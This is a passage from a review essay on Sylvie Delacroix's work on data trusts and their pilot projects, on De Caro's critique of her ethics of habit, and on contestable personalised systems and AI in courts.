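A leak of medical records could do much more damage, but the trustee might not have the money to pay for it. Delacroix and Lawrence admit that a strict duty may make little difference if the trustee cannot compensate the members. They ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance, who would pay for it, and whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors. They also raise the idea of a regulator to set training requirements and a code of conduct. This looks like their most promising suggestion, because a regulator with power to investigate would not have to wait for a member to sue.

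A trust's source of funding can also give its trustees a conflict of interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers private and public funding, fees from members, fees from the organisations that use the data, and charges for related services. A trust that depends on fees from data users earns more when it shares more, which puts its trustees in much the same position as the doctor who earns commission on prescriptions. A trust whose members want to share as little as possible could not fund itself this way. Public money avoids both problems, but somebody would have to oversee how the trusts spent it. The institute also imagines a bank sponsoring a trust for its customers, provided the two are strictly separate. The trust would still have to bargain with the bank that paid for it.

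A trustee's loyalty is also hard to define when members disagree. Delacroix and Lawrence reply mainly that people can choose between trusts, and add that a trust's terms can require the trustee to consult the members. This works best when the trust has one clear purpose and members can easily move to another trust.

The Ada Lovelace Institute imagines a data trust at Greenfields High School, where pupils and parents pool their rights over data held by an online learning platform. The pupils want to know what the platform collects and how long it keeps it, while the school wants to keep records for years and compare itself with other schools. The trustee comes from the board of a group that several schools have joined, and must protect the pupils and parents while also helping the school evaluate its software. A trustee with undivided loyalty to the pupils could hardly give the school's wishes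 equal weight, and a pupil who objected could not easily change schools.

### What the pilots have produced

In 2021 GPAI surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects or worked on related topics. They were generally optimistic about data trusts. Their projects already did many of the things people expect of a data trust, but doing all of them remained a challenge. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise said that data cooperatives already existed, while data trusts were a possible model that needed testing.

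The Data Trusts Initiative set out to provide those tests. It announced its first three pilots in 2022 (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023). One was in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) announced a year-long project to establish a community data trust, with workshops and a data competition. According to Gardner (2022), residents would be asked for their views on subjects including health, the environment and net zero. Some data about a town, such as environmental measurements, carry no GDPR rights that people could pool. Even a successful trust in Brixham would therefore be weak evidence that people can win better terms from a company by pooling their rights.

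The Born in Scotland pilot is closer to Delacroix's idea. It involves a University of Edinburgh study that collects information from pregnant women and their babies. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, the project aims to build a pilot trust and explore whether trust law could give participants more say than the broad consent they usually give at the start. Bell's *Data Trusts for Health Research* (2025) dates the project's funding to 2021–2025.

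According to the University of Edinburgh's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025), the team was preparing a focus group in February 2025. Up to 15 participants would watch a three-minute video about data trusts and discuss whether they would let one manage their health data. Bell mentions findings on participants' preferences, how to involve children and whether trusteeship should become a profession. In July 2026 the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* listed a blog, an animation and an infographic. All this research explores what a data trust might be like, and it cannot show how one would fare against a reluctant company.

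The General Practice Data Trust pilot was a response to the NHS opt-outs. Redhead and colleagues wanted to find out why people had opted out and whether a data trust would change their minds, not to set up a working trust. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 family doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two online focus groups with a total of 22 participants. Most participants were happy to share their records for research that helped the NHS, but distrusted private companies. They liked the idea of a data trust, though some feared that it would become another "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees". The focus groups were recruited through a patients' newsletter and included many people with experience of health care, so they may not represent patients in general.

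Redhead and colleagues propose a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity that can sign contracts in its own name. Voting members could elect trustees and, in some circumstances, remove them, which would give members a cheaper remedy than going to court. But the charity would serve the whole public, so its trustees would not owe undivided loyalty to the patients who supplied the data. Members would not have to be patients, and Redhead and colleagues suggest that admitting drug companies for a fee might be productive. They also doubt that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has the resources to oversee such a large body.

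The team later built an online portal that let people control how researchers used their health data, and tested it in two focus groups with members of UseMYData, a patient group. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* reports broad support for the idea, but names health data literacy as the biggest challenge, because people would need an education programme before they could take control. The participants had already joined a group concerned with patient data, so the general public would probably need even more help. In July 2026 the team was still analysing its results.

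## Whether an ethics of habit leaves enough room for reasoning

Delacroix hopes that data trusts will give people practice in questioning what they take for granted. This hope rests on her view that people can criticise their habits without stepping outside habit altogether. The philosopher Mario De Caro thinks people need more help from reasoning than she allows. His *Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?* is part of a symposium on her book in the journal *Jurisprudence*. Delacroix (2024) replied to the symposium in *Symposium on Habitual Ethics?*.

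De Caro, a friendly critic who took part in a workshop on Delacroix's manuscript, agrees with her that moral philosophers have neglected habit. Many of them hold a Kantian view like Christine Korsgaard's, which says that when people feel an impulse to act, they can step back and ask whether they could will acting on it as a law. On this view, only reasoning can show that a habit deserves to be followed.

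De Caro accepts that people rarely stop to reason, and that fast, unreflective responses make up most of moral life. He adds that neuroscientists have found that emotion and thought are entangled, since memory and attention involve emotion, and drives involve cognition. But he points out that the claim about unreflective responses is about how common they are. A person might act well out of habit a thousand times and stop to reason once, and that one occasion might matter most.

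### The pharmacist and the doctor

Delacroix tests the traditional view against the writings of minor Nazi perpetrators, taken from a study by Herlinde Pauer-Studer and David Velleman. A pharmacist called Kretschmer, who served in a unit that took part in mass executions, wrote home that the sight of the dead made him gloomy. But he told himself that his people were fighting for survival and that his distress was a weakness he could overcome by seeing more corpses: "Then it becomes a habit." Another perpetrator, a physician at Auschwitz with a doctorate in philosophy, was horrified when he first attended the gassings. Yet he described in a detached tone how he chose starving prisoners for his research and questioned them on the dissecting table before they died.

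In De Caro's reading of these cases, the men's revulsion was a moral response that came from the habits of their earlier lives, and the reasoning they used to overcome it led to atrocity.

The diaries support this reading less well than he suggests. Delacroix describes the revulsion as emotion and intuition, and does not trace it to earlier habits. The only habit Kretschmer mentions is the one he wanted to acquire, of looking at corpses without distress. So the diaries show feeling conflicting with bad reasoning, and a new habit helping to suppress the feeling. This fits Delacroix's view that habits can do good or harm, but it does not show that people can rely on old habits when their reasoning fails. The revulsion also did not stop either man. Delacroix says that so few diaries cannot support a general conclusion.

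Delacroix also discusses Adolf Eichmann, who cited Kant's principle to explain why he refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential sponsors. A Kantian would reply, surely correctly, that Eichmann misused the principle. But Delacroix worries that a person who believes he is acting on principle can stop noticing the people in front of him, and Eichmann's misuse of Kant may have felt to him like conscientious reasoning.

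### De Caro's two questions

Anyone who says that Kretschmer should have kept his revulsion already assumes that Nazi values were wrong. De Caro therefore asks what kind of thing moral values are. He suspects that Delacroix shares the pragmatist view that values exist only in concrete situations, in what people do, and not as abstract objects. He mentions Hilary Putnam's version, in which values depend on physical facts without being identical to them, so two worlds with the same physical facts could not differ in value.

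De Caro also asks how people can tell whether to keep a habit or drop it. They can't rely on social pressure, since a German under the Nazis was right to keep decent habits that those around him wanted him to give up, and someone in a racist town is right to give up habits that the neighbours approve of. De Caro thinks people can tell these cases apart only by reasoning about the situation.

De Caro gives the example of Jim, who grew up among racists and later came to see racism as deeply immoral. Jim comes across a wounded woman from another ethnic group. He feels repugnance and wants to run away, but makes a rational effort to overcome the feeling and helps her. De Caro concedes that such moments may be rare, but argues that moral growth depends on them.

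Delacroix could answer by drawing on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who held that by the time people face a crucial choice, they have done most of the choosing, because the choice depends on what they have learned to notice. Jim can overcome his repugnance by reasoning only because he sees that the woman needs help and already distrusts his first reaction.

De Caro doesn't say how Jim came to reject racism. If an argument convinced him, reasoning was decisive. Delacroix's account fits better if he spent years working alongside people he had been taught to despise and only later found reasons for what he had come to see. Many real changes of mind probably involve both, so Jim's case cannot settle the disagreement.

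### How people criticise their own habits

Delacroix denies that anyone can judge habits from a standpoint outside all habit. In her view, people can judge them only with the emotions, practices and habits of evaluation that their society has helped to form. She must therefore explain how someone brought up with bad habits could ever notice that they are bad.

Delacroix appeals to a kind of attention that she calls "a way of having a habit". She says it is not a "meta-habit", a further habit that supervises the rest. Two doctors may follow the same diagnostic routine, for example, while only one stays alert to patients who do not fit it.

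This attention requires Socratic humility, an awareness of how little one knows. It also requires responsiveness to "the other", by which Delacroix means anyone we have not learned to see as having a claim on us. She takes an example from the philosopher Janna van Grunsven. Many autistic people hum, rock or flap their hands, and other people often see this as a meaningless symptom. The experts' theory that autistic people cannot understand minds encourages this view. Through contact with autistic people and careful attention, others can learn to see what the movements express.

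Reasoning still has a place in Delacroix's account. In 2016–17 she ran a law and ethics class at University College London on the trolley dilemma, which is usually about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. The students debated the dilemma and said what they would do, but most did otherwise when they faced a version of it in virtual reality. They then tried to explain the difference in a seminar.

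The exercise shows that people under pressure may not act on their considered views, but it cannot show whether the view or the action was better. The students also had to reason about the mismatch to learn anything from it. Delacroix wants more small forums of this sort, where people can turn half-formed intuitions into arguments. She objects mainly to reasoning that loses touch with the people it concerns. Delacroix and De Caro are therefore closer on his second question than the book's praise of unreflective intelligence suggests.

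### What makes attention reliable

De Caro does not go on to ask what makes this kind of attention good. Self-doubt improves people only if they doubt the right things, but Kretschmer doubted his revulsion. Meeting others has the same limit, since a man in a racist town can listen humbly to his neighbours' grievances and become more racist. Delacroix avoids an endless series of habits supervising other habits by denying that attention is a higher habit, but she still needs a standard for telling good attention from bad.

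Delacroix draws on Rahel Jaeggi's idea of immanent criticism, which judges a practice by norms already at work in it, even if nobody has put them into words. In the book's foreword, Simon Blackburn compares moral criticism to testing factual beliefs. People can't test all their beliefs at once, but they can rely on some while they examine others.

This works well where a society has some decent norms to start from, and less well where most of its norms are corrupt. Delacroix makes a similar point against Bill Pollard, who counts a habit as rational if it coheres with the person's worldview. She replies that a worldview can easily stretch to accommodate abhorrent habits. She can say that her account does better because meeting a victim may reveal something the worldview leaves out. But Kretschmer saw his victims and explained his distress away. Saying that their suffering should have outweighed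 his ideology relies on a value, which raises De Caro's first question again.

De Caro has the same difficulty. If we decide by reasoning which habits to keep, he must say what makes Jim's reasoning better than Kretschmer's. He calls Nazi and racist values obviously wrong, and they are, but this does not explain how someone who grew up with them could come to see that by reasoning.

### Too much to ask

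Another commentator on the book accepts most of Delacroix's account but thinks she asks too much of ordinary people. Delacroix wants them to treat another person's point of view as possibly expressing "a whole way of being". The commentator thinks it would be enough for people to grasp what a particular experience means to someone else and connect it with their own lives.

The commentator also thinks people need more self-knowledge than an awareness that they may be wrong. Strong attachments to particular people, or the need for a secure place in a community, can blind them to the needs of others. Kretschmer's letter is a good example, because in it he told his family that the posting let him support them.

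The commentator then applies the theory to mercy in criminal courts. Judges learn to concentrate on the offence and the offender's guilt, and after enough cases they may no longer see the person in the dock. A trained habit of mercy can correct this, but it can also be biased, because judges feel compassion most easily for offenders who seem like themselves. As safeguards, the commentator proposes that judges first decide what justice requires and then give public reasons for any mercy they show. These safeguards give reasoning a specific role in checking the habit where it is most likely to go wrong.

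### When a system does the thinking

Law can also weaken people's readiness to reason. Sean Coyle's *The Return of Habits* (2017) gives an admiring summary of Delacroix's earlier article "Law and Habits". The article starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a legal system could exist even if only its officials accepted its rules. Hart feared that everyone else might then follow like sheep.

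Delacroix connects this with Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which holds that legitimate law helps people do what they already have reason to do and saves them from working everything out for themselves. As Coyle explains, Delacroix thinks this convenience can turn obedience into a habit. Fewer people then ask whether the law still serves them, although its authority depends on some of them asking. She worries here that people will reason too little, which puts her on De Caro's side.

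Delacroix sees a similar danger in personalised technology, which also saves people the trouble of deciding. She considers the objection that every environment limits what people encounter and that people need some stability to form habits. She replies that platforms, unlike other surroundings, shape their users without letting users shape them. More transparency would not be enough, because people can understand the profile a platform has built of them and still be unable to escape it.

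People can use these tools to choose whom to follow and what to hide, so Delacroix goes too far when she says that the tools allow no constructive input. But people cannot use them to change what the system is designed to do, such as keep them on the site for longer.

The book gives only weak evidence that personalisation makes habits rigid. Delacroix's main illustration is the invented woman with the burglar alarm, whose friends and politics change a great deal. The story supports the claim only if she then finds it harder to change again. Delacroix also cites an experiment in which Facebook researchers altered what users saw to find out whether emotions spread, but a change in mood is not a rigid habit. She acknowledges that studies of social media and political polarisation have mixed results, and that Black Lives Matter activists used the same platforms to change how people saw police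 violence. A better test, which the book does not include, would be to follow similar people with and without personalised feeds for several years and compare how often their interests and opinions changed.

### Aisha's science lessons

Delacroix explains ensemble contestability, her proposal for letting users challenge such systems, through an invented example. Aisha and her twin brother Paul study from home with a program that selects lessons to suit each pupil. Aisha asks why her science lessons are so much easier than Paul's. Delacroix compares four ways the program could respond:

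| Design | What happens | Delacroix's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified model | Aisha gets a link to a rough approximation of the algorithm | She does not know what to make of it and cannot change anything |
| Counterfactual explanation | The coordinator says that different psychological test results would probably have brought harder work | She gains no control, and the low expectations may fulfil themselves |
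| Systems side by side | Aisha sees what differently built systems would recommend | She begins to question the easy lessons and may ask to switch |
| Regular switching | Pupils move between systems and report on each, while parents, teachers and the wider community debate the aims | Public debate helps to keep the questioning alive |

In the third design, one alternative system ignores the psychological tests. Another has two versions, one trained on data from girls' schools and the other on data from boys' schools. Aisha suspects she would cope well with harder work, and she can use the girls' school version to find out.

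The name comes from ensemble methods in machine learning, where engineers train several models and combine their outputs, for instance by a vote. Delacroix would leave out the vote so that users can see where the models disagree and what led each to its result.

The third and fourth designs give Aisha far more to work with than an explanation of a decision already made. But she still has to decide which of the three recommendations is best for her, which means comparing them, forming a view of what her education is for and defending that view to the coordinator. De Caro wanted Delacroix to credit this kind of deliberate reasoning, and Delacroix's proposal would not work without it.

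The proposal also has practical difficulties. Systems built by one company may share a blind spot, so their agreement could falsely reassure pupils. Regular switching means some pupils will spend weeks with a system that suits them badly. Delacroix herself worries that people will tire of having to form opinions, and wants public debate to keep them interested. She reports no trial of the proposal, so it is hard to know how many pupils would behave like Aisha.

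### Judges, algorithms and language models

Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, applies this line of thought to the courts. She builds on Murdoch and on philosophers of law, including Delacroix, who stress perception, and she raises no objection to Delacroix's account. Delacroix thanks her in the book, so the paper is more a colleague's support than an independent test.

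Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, helps people improve their moral perception, the ability to see others as having inner lives that matter. She thinks artificial intelligence threatens to undo this progress. A model works with quantifiable features and may miss what a judge would learn from facing the defendant. A model trained on past rulings also tends to repeat them, whereas judges change their minds and new judges replace old ones. The EU's AI Act requires the final decision to remain with a human, but Van Grunsven thinks this gives limited protection because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation.

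Van Grunsven admits that human judges often fail to see people properly. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employers won 92% of court cases. The figure does not show how many claims deserved to succeed, but van Grunsven treats it as a failure of perception. If she is right, this is also a problem for Delacroix, since judges can meet disabled people in court and still misperceive them. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests that software could help by pointing out where judges are known to go wrong.

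Delacroix is more hopeful about language models. In a 2025 article that van Grunsven describes, she proposes using them as "transitional conversational spaces". A judge, for example, might develop moral perception by exploring different readings of a case in conversation with one. Designers would measure success by how well the system helped people with different outlooks work out meanings together, rather than by how well it passed on information or predicted behaviour.

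Van Grunsven thinks the idea is worth exploring but remains pessimistic. She argues that judges understand people partly because people affect them, which no machine can replicate. Delacroix's proposal requires only the judge to be affected, not the machine. But a model that adapted to each judge's outlook could become another personalised system of the kind her book warns against. Researchers could test this by comparing judges who use such a tool with judges who do not, to see which group notices more about the people in front of them.
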